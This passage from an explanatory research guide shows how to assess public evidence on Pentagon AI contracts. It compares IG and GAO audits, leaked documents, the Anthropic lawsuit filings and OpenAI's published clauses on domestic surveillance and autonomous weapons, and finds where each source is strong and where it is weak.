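The audit also shows why the agency's replies are worth reading. The auditors listed 10 of their 12 recommendations as unresolved, and MeriTalk reported that the CDAO did not agree with 10. But in its replies, the CDAO rejected four of the 10 and said it agreed with five, though the auditors thought its plans for those five were inadequate. The Pentagon redacted the reply to the last one. In an attachment near the end of the report, the CDAO also wrote that it wanted data sharing to be as close as possible to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose", a policy that could matter a great deal for surveillance.

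The Department of War has since announced that the War Data Platform, which grew out of Advana, received a clean independent opinion on its controls over financial reporting. The IG had excluded the financial systems from its audit, so this opinion doesn't contradict the IG's findings or show that the CDAO has fixed the problems.

### Delay, secrecy and independence

Audits of AI are often out of date by the time they appear. The table compares the four reports by the age of their main evidence.

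| Report | Main evidence | Published | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG evaluation of the CDAO | Documents and interviews to June 2024 | November 2024 | 5 months |
| GAO on AI purchases | Agreements signed by February 2025 | April 2026 | 14 months |
| IG audit of Advana | Access forms from April 2025 | May 2026 | 13 months |
| GAO on responsible AI | Survey to August 2025 | October 2026 | 14 months |

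Auditors update some facts before they publish, as GAO did with the staffing figures. But the study of AI purchases took 18 months. If GAO had begun a similar study of the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks on the day they were announced, 1 May 2026, it would finish around November 2027. By then the companies would probably have replaced the models, and the parties might have changed the terms.

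Auditors may put sensitive findings in a classified annex or a separate classified report, which leaves the public version incomplete. Congressional committees also attach classified annexes to some bills and reports, and these can include instructions about AI programmes that outsiders never see. The Advana report at least shows where text is missing. Each paragraph starts with a marking, "U" for unclassified or "CUI" for controlled unclassified information, and many of the CUI paragraphs are blank. For example, the Pentagon withheld the descriptions of all three systems that the auditors examined closely.

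IGs have also become more vulnerable to political pressure. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. In October 2025 Oversight.gov, which collects IG reports from across the government, went offline after the White House budget office held back funding for the council that runs it. The site later returned, but downloading reports is safer than relying on links. GAO is better protected because the president can't dismiss its head.

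Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has affected the Pentagon IG's work on AI. The office published an unflattering audit of Advana 15 months after Storch's removal, which is some evidence that it can still criticise the department. But it had chosen that topic in 2024, under Storch. A loss of independence would probably show first in what the office chooses to study. Outsiders can watch for projects that disappear from its list without a report, narrower objectives, and a growing share of audits requested by the department. None of these is proof, since the objectives of the 2024 CDAO evaluation also narrowed, apparently for ordinary reasons.

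### Senator Warren's requests for the contracts

Members of Congress can also ask an agency for contracts directly. Senator Warren wrote to the defense secretary on 23 March 2026. In the 6 July letter about the agreements for classified networks, Warren said this earlier request had produced no real details.

The July letter has ten numbered questions and a two-week deadline. Besides the full text of the eight companies' agreements, the first question asks for:

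- any changes proposed during negotiations
- whether all eight companies agreed to the same terms, and the reasons for any differences
- whether the Pentagon offered any of them terms it had not offered Anthropic in February
- whether OpenAI's language on 1 May was the same as on 28 February

Complete answers would settle several questions that the FOIA releases leave open. For example, if the Pentagon counted the February negotiations as part of the same process, the proposed changes should include the drafts on refusal rates that The Intercept's request left out.

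Other questions are about practices that no contract would reveal, such as whether the Pentagon uses AI to choose targets, how it checks the results, and whether it analyses commercial data on Americans in bulk. Warren also noted that the Pentagon's announcement measured success only by how much people used AI, with more than 1.3 million employees having tried it in five months.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon replied to the July letter. If it did, it probably hadn't given Warren a full set of publishable contracts by 8 September, when The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network documents for every company except OpenAI. The Pentagon could have replied privately or in classified form. Evidence of a reply could appear on Warren's website, in later letters that mention it, or in transcripts of hearings where defense officials testify.

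An individual senator has little power to force an answer. FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department has long interpreted this rule as applying to committees and their chairs, not to members acting alone. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the majority party's support. Warren is in the minority, so the Pentagon could ignore the deadline with little legal risk.

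Letters like these are still useful to researchers because they record the agency's silence as of a certain date, and their footnotes collect press releases and news reports. But a question in a letter isn't evidence that its premise is true. Warren's question about whether other companies got terms that Anthropic was refused shows only that she suspects they did or wants to rule it out.

### What an audit could establish about a vendor's safeguards

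None of the four audits provides information about the limits in the government's agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI or Anthropic. The October GAO study therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's safeguards are weak, and the April study doesn't prove that auditors have checked the frontier contracts.

An audit with the right scope could do much better. A GAO report that identified the agreement and its latest modification and quoted the clause would be nearly as good evidence of the contract's wording as the signed page. A summary by auditors who had read the clause would be somewhat weaker, because a summary can omit an exception. A statement such as "officials told us that the contract prohibits" would be only slightly better evidence than a press release, because officials are usually more careful with auditors than with reporters.

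Audits have the biggest advantage over other sources in showing whether anyone follows the clause. The Advana auditors checked a rule against the list of systems it applied to and counted the exceptions. An inspector general could test a ban on domestic surveillance the same way, by checking a sample of the military's uses of a model against the contract and reporting how many broke its terms. The public version could give the number without describing any operation. Such an audit would need usable logs, a clause clear enough to test, and a defense secretary who didn't stop it.

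## Using leaks and court filings

Auditors and FOIA requesters depend on an agency to hand over its files. Contract details can also become public without the agency's agreement, when an insider leaks them or a vendor sues the government and both sides file evidence.

### Three grades of leaked evidence

Leaked evidence about a contract comes in three forms, which support different claims:

- **A document the public can read.** Readers can check the wording, dates and signatures, and can see which pages are missing. If the document is genuine, it is good evidence of the exact terms of that version.
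- **A reporter's description of a document.** This is good evidence that the document exists and of what it is broadly about. It is weaker evidence of the precise terms, as any summary is.
- **An unnamed person's account.** Its value depends on whether the person read the contract or only heard about it, what they gain by talking, and how many others confirm it independently.

A single article often mixes all three, so readers have to check the attribution of each claim. The word "reportedly" usually means that the outlet is repeating someone else's reporting, as when Fortune (2026) wrote that the military had "reportedly" been using Claude in its war with Iran.

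### Checking that a document is genuine

Reporters usually start checking a leaked contract by looking at the file's metadata, which may include the author's name and the dates the file was created and last saved. A file created months after the date on the contract needs an explanation, though it may just be a later scan. Sources often remove metadata to protect themselves. When it is present, it is easy to edit, so a match is only mild evidence that the contract is authentic.

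Public records are a better test because a forger would have to get many small facts right. For a Pentagon agreement, reporters can compare the award number, contracting office, company name, date and amount with the entry on SAM.gov. They can also check the digits after the office code. In HQ0883-25-9-0012, for example, 25 is the fiscal year and 9 marks an OTA. The strongest matches are with facts that were not yet public when the reporter received the document. Defense award data is published after a 90-day delay, so a forger could not have copied an amount that appeared only later.

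A second source helps only if that person knows about the document independently. Two employees who received it in the same email can confirm that it circulated, but they may not know whether anyone signed it.

Reporters also ask the parties to respond. If a company disputes one figure and ignores the rest, it has probably recognised the document. A refusal to discuss leaks means very little. Even a confirmation can be unreliable, as it was with the disputed OpenAI text.

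A genuine document can still mislead if it is only one part of a larger agreement or if a later version has replaced it. OpenAI's February amendment, for example, may have been replaced after the changes Axios reported. Leakers also choose what to pass on. An employee who opposes a project will probably pick the most embarrassing email, while an executive may pick the clause that makes the company look careful.

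The date a document became public also matters. In the California lawsuit over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the government cited an article that published what it described as an internal memo by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The memo, dated 27 February, called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". The Pentagon made its decision on 3 March, and the government's index dates the article 4 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that officials knew about the memo when they made the decision.

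### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google's work on Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, became public in March 2018. Google, a subcontractor to ECS Federal, said the technology flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth only $9 million.

Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Maven. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) quotes their description of the project as "a customized AI surveillance engine" that detected vehicles and tracked their movements. The letter is good evidence of how employees who signed it understood Maven, but weaker evidence of the contract's terms, since most signers had probably never seen the contract.

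At the end of May, The Intercept and other outlets reported on internal Google emails from September 2017. Sales staff expected about $15 million at first and thought this could grow to $250 million a year. They also linked the project to a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. In another email, a senior Google scientist urged colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the deal.

The emails show that Maven mattered more to Google's business than Greene's figure suggested. Her figure could still have been accurate, because $9 million may have been the amount committed so far and $15 million the expected total. The $250 million was a sales forecast, and Google never came close to earning that much from Maven. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A headline about "Google's $250 million drone contract" would have been wrong even though the emails were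 genuine.

The emails were less useful for settling the argument about Maven's purpose, because Google and its employees could agree on what the software did and how its results could be used, and still disagree about whether the work was "non-offensive". Software that finds vehicles in video does not fire at anyone, but an analyst can use its results to choose a target.

### Israel's Project Nimbus, 2025

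Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion agreement, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In October 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked finance ministry documents, which they said included a finalised version of the agreement.

According to their reports, the agreement bars the companies from suspending or limiting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their standard terms. It also sets up a secret signal for cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company is supposed to pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code. For Italy (+39), the payment would be 3,900 shekels.

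Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong" and that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality duties under lawful orders. Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law.

None of these replies clearly denies that the clauses exist. Amazon's describes what the company does, and a company can sign a clause it never carries out. Google's terms could apply to Nimbus, but the main agreement could override them where the two conflict. A reader with the full text could look for a clause stating which document takes precedence. The leak also doesn't show that either company ever sent a signal payment.

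The Nimbus papers suggest checking whether a US agreement lets the vendor suspend service if the customer breaks the usage terms. A ban on certain uses is much weaker if the vendor has to keep supplying a customer who ignores it. However, the papers are not evidence about any US agreement.

### OpenAI and the drone-swarm competition, 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a six-month, $100 million prize competition for software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies chosen to compete. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* identified a team led by Applied Intuition and cited a document as its source for OpenAI's role.

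Bloomberg also covered two of OpenAI's rivals in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) and *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The evidence for the individual claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Basis given |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models will turn voice commands into digital instructions | A document Bloomberg reviewed |
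| They won't operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority | Two unnamed people |
| Anthropic submitted a proposal | Unnamed people |
| Google withdrew on 11 February | One person briefed on the matter |
| Google withdrew after an internal ethics review | Records that refer to the review |

OpenAI's account is compatible with the document. According to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had not submitted its own proposal and would play a minimal part. StartupTalky also reports that OpenAI would supply only an open-source model, not its most advanced ones, and might help with installation.

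The claim that OpenAI's technology would stay out of targeting is the most reassuring, but it has weaker support than the claim about voice commands. It is also narrower than it sounds. If the model mistranslates a commander's order to attack, the drones could do the wrong thing even though the model has no authority to choose targets. "Minimal" may describe OpenAI's share of the work rather than how much depends on it. Because others can run an open-source model on their own computers, a small role for the company could also mean that it has little control over how its model is used.

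After Bloomberg named SpaceX and xAI as participants in the competition, both companies declined to comment and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Particle.news' *Reports Say SpaceX and xAI Are Competing in Classified Pentagon Drone-Swarm Software*. The lack of confirmation is a reason for caution but not evidence that Bloomberg was wrong, since few people can confirm the details of a classified competition.

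### Legal risks to sources

People who leak contract documents can face serious penalties. Under the Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison per count. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021 for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes. Even when nothing is classified, a federal employee who reveals a company's confidential business information risks a year in prison and dismissal. A company employee risks being fired and sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

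Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but it does not protect them for giving documents to reporters. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew rules that had mostly stopped it from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations.

These risks affect which facts come out. Unclassified company emails, like those about Maven, are safer to leak than a classified attachment that sets rules for using a model in combat. Reporters may also describe a document rather than publish it if its layout or wording could identify the source, which leaves readers with weaker evidence.

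Officials who speak anonymously with their superiors' approval run much less risk than those who leak without it. In February 2026 a Pentagon source told Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". The remark supported the department's negotiating position, so the source may have had little to fear. Anonymous accounts may therefore overrepresent what officials want the public to hear.

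### What the Anthropic lawsuits revealed

A lawsuit forces both sides to be more specific than they would be in the press. Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March 2026, and the two cases produced several kinds of evidence about its Pentagon contracts.

| Filing | Who is responsible for it | What it added | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | Anthropic's lawyers | An account of its earlier terms | One side's story, and not sworn |
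| Declaration | A named witness, under penalty of perjury | What Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February | The witness chooses what to include |
| Administrative record | The agency, which certifies it | Negotiating emails and the memo behind the designation | It includes press articles, which don't become more reliable by being filed |
| Legal brief | A party's lawyers | Government concessions | Argument, not evidence |
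| Court opinion | The judges | Which facts neither side disputed | It may summarise a contract term without quoting it |

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) needs the most care. It describes Claude as "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems and cites The New York Times. Anthropic's lawyers relied on a newspaper for a claim about their own client's product, so a journalist who attributed the claim to "court documents" would make it sound better supported than it is. One footnote also dates an Anthropic announcement to June 2026, three months after the lawyers filed the complaint.

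#### The earlier terms

Anthropic says the looser terms for government customers were in an addendum to its usage policy. Under its July 2025 agreement with the CDAO, the company was to help work out possible uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype. The court adds that the agreement was to last two years.

It is less clear who had accepted the two bans at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic's lawyers claim in the complaint that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions". The court found only that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the policy. The CDAO agreement may also include the bans, and The Intercept's FOIA papers on Anthropic are the obvious place to check.

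The exact wording of the bans also matters. The complaint refers in one place to "lethal autonomous warfare" and in another adds "without human oversight", which might allow an autonomous weapon that a person supervises. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, quoted an Anthropic witness's summary of the restrictions, not the clause itself. None of these phrases should appear in quotation marks as the contract's wording until someone has compared them with the policy.

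The evidence that the bans existed in some form is strong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Washington appeals court also described them as contractual prohibitions, although it ruled for the government.

#### The negotiation

Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. According to the complaint, the Pentagon had by then extended its demand for "all lawful use" terms beyond GenAI.mil to every current and future deployment of Claude.

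In his emails, Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it. His main argument for the surveillance ban was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave a sworn account of the 24 February meeting, which the government did not dispute. She said Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Her account is good evidence that Hegseth said this, but his remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI or Google had asked for in their own negotiations, because he was trying to persuade Anthropic to give in.

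#### Why sworn statements carry more weight

A witness who knowingly lies in a declaration can go to prison for up to five years, while a misleading press statement usually causes only some embarrassment. Opposing lawyers also look for mistakes. Under this pressure, officials narrowed or dropped several claims they had made elsewhere.

In the memo behind the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a sworn declaration three weeks later, he stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A general might reasonably object to making such a call during an operation, but asking for an exception to a ban is more limited than needing a vendor's approval for operations in general.

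The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses swore that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Hegseth had announced on social media that he was banning military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed him to do so.

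Companies also change their emphasis to suit their audience. On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured customers that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. In court, Anthropic's witnesses said that more than a hundred business customers had made worried inquiries and that the company could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Both accounts could be true, since customers can worry about a rule that doesn't apply to them. But Anthropic wanted to calm its customers in March, and it had to show the court serious harm.

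Sworn evidence can still be wrong or incomplete. On 12 May the government sent the Washington court a letter to "update statements" in its brief and in a declaration, according to the docket published by Clearinghouse. Anyone quoting either document should read that letter first. An "undisputed" fact is one the other side did not contest, perhaps because it did not affect the legal argument, and it may not have been independently checked.

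Judges can also draw opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Lin called the government's record "slim", while the majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. They also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, but the Washington judges traced the decision to a refusal by the company, in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Both courts described the two bans and the Pentagon's demand in similar terms, so the contract facts are safer to rely on than either court's view of the motives.

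#### What was sealed, and how to check

The parties seem to have sealed little of the main evidence. In the California case, the government filed the entire administrative record on the public docket, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. In the Washington case, Clearinghouse lists no sealed filings and lists Anthropic's 422-page appendix as public. Its list for the California case stops at 16 March, so it would not show any filings sealed later. Parties in the California case normally need the judge's permission to seal a document, so searching the full docket for "seal" should reveal most sealed filings.

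A public court record can still lack the contracts, because the lawsuits were about whether the designation was legal. The government had to file the documents behind that decision, not every agreement it had with Anthropic or its partners.

Copies of the complaint on blogs and university websites are useful leads, but they may be incomplete. The court stamps each page with a case number, document number and page number, so readers can check a copy against the docket. The complaint is document 1 in case 3:26-cv-01996 and has 48 pages and three separate exhibits. PACER, the federal courts' online records system, charges for most documents, but CourtListener has free copies of many filings from both cases.

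## Checking a claim about what a contract forbids

A company can truthfully announce that its contract forbids some use of its AI even if the clause has exceptions or only repeats the law. An outsider has to compare the announcement with the clause to learn how much the contract restricts that use.

### Five steps

1. **Write the claim as a testable sentence.** "OpenAI's contract bans mass surveillance" is too vague. A better version is "As of 2 March 2026, the agreement forbids the Pentagon to search bulk data about Americans with OpenAI's models, even if Pentagon lawyers consider the search legal." The last part matters most, because without it the contract may add nothing to existing law.

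2. **Find the clause.** Where to look depends on how the agency bought the system. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that an ordinary commercial purchase starts from the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. In an OTA the parties negotiate everything, so there is no default to assume. If nobody has published the clause, the claim is uncheckable for now.

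3. **Read its conditions and exceptions.** Mark every word that narrows the ban, such as "where", "except" or "intentionally", and think of a use that each one would let through.

4. **List the laws and policies it refers to, and who may change them.** A ban that depends on a department's own policy may last only as long as the policy does.

5. **Ask who can enforce it.** Someone has to notice a breach, decide that it is one, and have the power to do something about it in time.

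### OpenAI's red lines and its published clauses

On 28 February 2026, the day after its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI published three "red lines" and two paragraphs of contract language. It added two more sentences on 2 March.

| Red line | Published clause | What the clause leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the laws it cites; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance | Monitoring that is lawful and has some constraint, or that isn't intentional |
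| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them if law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems | The model will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires a person's approval |

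Unlike the red lines, the clauses all have conditions. The March wording is broader than the red line in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance in general and not only "mass" surveillance.

In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the red lines "are also reflected in our signed agreement". His statement could be true even if the agreement's clauses are narrower than the red lines. Neither of The Intercept's two articles on its FOIA papers reports finding the published clauses in the 27 February amendment, so readers would need to check the released file for them.

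### "All lawful purposes"

The first published clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and unnamed safety and oversight protocols. Tillipman reads this as giving OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use. Anthropic had asked for two exceptions that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful.

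A promise to obey the law still has some value in a contract. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat a violation as a breach of its contract.

How much the promise protects depends on who controls the rules it cites.

| Rule cited in the clauses | Who can change it |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth Amendment, which limits searches | Courts, by reinterpreting it; amending the text takes Congress and the states |
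| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), National Security Act, and Posse Comitatus Act, which limits military involvement in law enforcement | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The president |
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, and other Pentagon directives | The Pentagon |

The government can also reinterpret a rule without changing it. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying commercial data about Americans, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. The meaning of "lawful" may therefore depend on an opinion that outsiders can't read.

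One critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies later. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change wouldn't loosen the contract's terms.

The published text only slightly supports this reply. The clauses cite the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but they do so in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. The executive order is also cited without a date, and the years attached to the surveillance laws are just the years Congress passed them. A clause elsewhere in the agreement could fix all of these rules as they stood on the day of signing, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

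### The autonomous-weapons clause

The word "independently" still allows a model to pick targets for a person to approve. The clause also has no effect unless some rule requires human control, and a rule that clearly does is hard to find.

Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, wrote in July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably meet that standard by deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. If so, the clause forbids very little beyond what the Pentagon is already forbidden to do. A more generous reading is that "human control" loosely describes the directive's standard, which would make the clause a promise to follow the directive.

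The term "autonomous weapons" is a problem because, as Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "no one can agree" on what it means. Congress could strengthen the clause by requiring human control in law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval doesn't make them law.

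OpenAI relies partly on the clause, but its main argument is that its models can't power a fully autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud. The next section examines that argument.

### "Intentionally" and domestic surveillance

The February wording covered only "private information". Axios pointed out that this would have excluded location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. The March wording closes much of that gap. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance and adds that the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired" personal data.

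Critics have focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies have long distinguished between targeting Americans and collecting their data incidentally while looking for something else. Laperruque cites U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military got data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "intentional" surveillance.

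The word "surveillance" may also cover less than it seems to. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that the word means collecting data, not searching data it already has. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that the Pentagon probably wouldn't regard building dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't neutral, but Laperruque makes much the same point.

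The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026) notes that this phrase could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids, and thinks the agreement's structure favours the second reading.

The March wording seems to forbid an analyst from using purchased location data to follow a named American. It is much less clear that it forbids asking a model to list everyone in a purchased dataset who visited a certain mosque, which is closer to what most people mean by mass surveillance. Defining "surveillance" to include searches would remove the doubt.

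An OpenAI official has also been wrong about what the law allows. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon gather or analyse commercial data in bulk, Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security chief, answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". But a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. The Pentagon has told Senator Ron Wyden that lawyers at the Defense Intelligence Agency approved its purchases of location data. A court might one day agree with Mulligan, but the Pentagon evidently considers the practice lawful, and under this contract its view matters most in the meantime.

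### The promise about intelligence agencies

On 2 March, OpenAI reported the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. That assurance isn't in either of the two new sentences of contract language. It may be in an unpublished clause or an email, or an official may have given it orally.

Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said such a limit would belong in the contract rather than in a tweet.

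According to OpenAI's website, serving these agencies would take "a new agreement", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification". A modification is easier to make and harder for outsiders to notice, because it would add to an existing agreement instead of creating an award with its own number.

Even a binding exclusion would leave gaps. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the system, and whether an agency could have another part of the Pentagon run a task for it. The February clauses include rules for "intelligence activities", so the parties apparently expected someone at the Pentagon to use the models for intelligence work.

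### Who could enforce the terms

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". This is misleading, because a company with a standard federal contract usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim. OpenAI may have better rights under its OTA. Tillipman notes that the usual law on contract disputes doesn't apply to OTAs, so OpenAI has whatever remedies it negotiated, which it hasn't published.

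Termination would also come after the contested use, and the Pentagon might not accept it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

Altman doesn't seem to expect OpenAI to decide such questions. He told staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The people whose data a model searched couldn't normally enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it.

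### Are OpenAI's terms better than earlier ones?

OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any previous one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It argues that other companies reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI kept control of its "safety stack", the filters and other technical controls around a model. It also says its security-cleared staff will be involved.

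Critics reply that OpenAI gave up something more important, the right to forbid a lawful use. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote that the agreement does allow domestic surveillance, because existing intelligence powers permit it.

OpenAI answers that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. The February clauses don't make it explicit, at least in the published part. If they had, OpenAI probably would not have needed to add the March wording. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar, although Brown thought the update addressed them.

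Judging by what is public, Anthropic's bans were broader than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI's filters could stop a forbidden use before it happens. Tillipman (2026) suggests that this control might constrain the Pentagon even more than the terms Anthropic wanted. That depends on whether the filters work as described and whether the Pentagon can order OpenAI to change them. Outsiders know even less about the two contracts than OpenAI, which qualifies its own comparison of them with "based on what we know".

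### What an excerpt can't show

If a company publishes a few paragraphs of a contract and has copied them accurately, outsiders can learn that the contract contains those words, but they can't tell from the excerpt how the rest of the contract affects them.

What a contract forbids often depends on how it defines its terms. Under FISA, "U.S. persons" normally covers citizens and permanent residents, but not someone in the country on a work visa. The contract could use that definition or a wider one. It could also define "surveillance" or "autonomous weapons" in a way that changes what the whole clause forbids.

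An order-of-precedence clause determines which term applies when two conflict. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, while the Pentagon is allowed to use the system for all lawful purposes. These terms conflict if a filter blocks a lawful request, and Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that the contract language establishing which one applies hasn't been made public.

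The excerpt also leaves out remedies, such as how much notice a party must give before terminating and whether the other side gets a chance to fix the problem. It can become outdated too. The parties hadn't signed the March wording when Axios reported on it, and they may have changed the terms again since.

Companies also tend to publish their most reassuring passages. When critics attacked the February clauses, OpenAI negotiated new ones rather than pointing to stronger existing text. This suggests the unpublished part of the contract had no better surveillance clause at the time. Mulligan later wrote to a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told The Atlantic that the public has to choose between "trusting OpenAI or not", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

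### What is known of the other vendors' terms

The evidence for each vendor's terms differs so much that comparing them directly is risky.

| Vendor | Reported terms | Best source | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Court findings | Strong that the bans existed, weaker on their wording |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with the conditions above | Its own excerpt | Good for the published words only |
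| Google | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement about surveillance and weapons | One unnamed person, through The Information | Moderate on the permission, weak on the wording |
| xAI | Similar to OpenAI's | Press reports | Weak |
| All eight companies announced on 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | The Pentagon's announcement | Strong on the permission, silent on any limits |

#### Anthropic

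The court record is the best evidence of Anthropic's earlier limits, although the exact clause isn't public. Anthropic has also said that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were never use cases in its Pentagon contracts. That is a weaker claim than saying the contracts prohibited them, since a contract can leave out a use without forbidding it. Zvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was content to continue under its existing contract and believed the contract preserved the red lines.

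These terms matter less for current military use than they did. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving to other companies' models.

#### Google

The Information reported Google's classified deal in late April 2026. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces the report to a single person familiar with the matter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" permission, but who could be the same person. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters story with more of the reported wording, which Reuters could not verify. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* credits The Information for the deal but presents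 a quotation from the contract as fact. A reader could easily count these as four confirmations of the wording when it has only one source.

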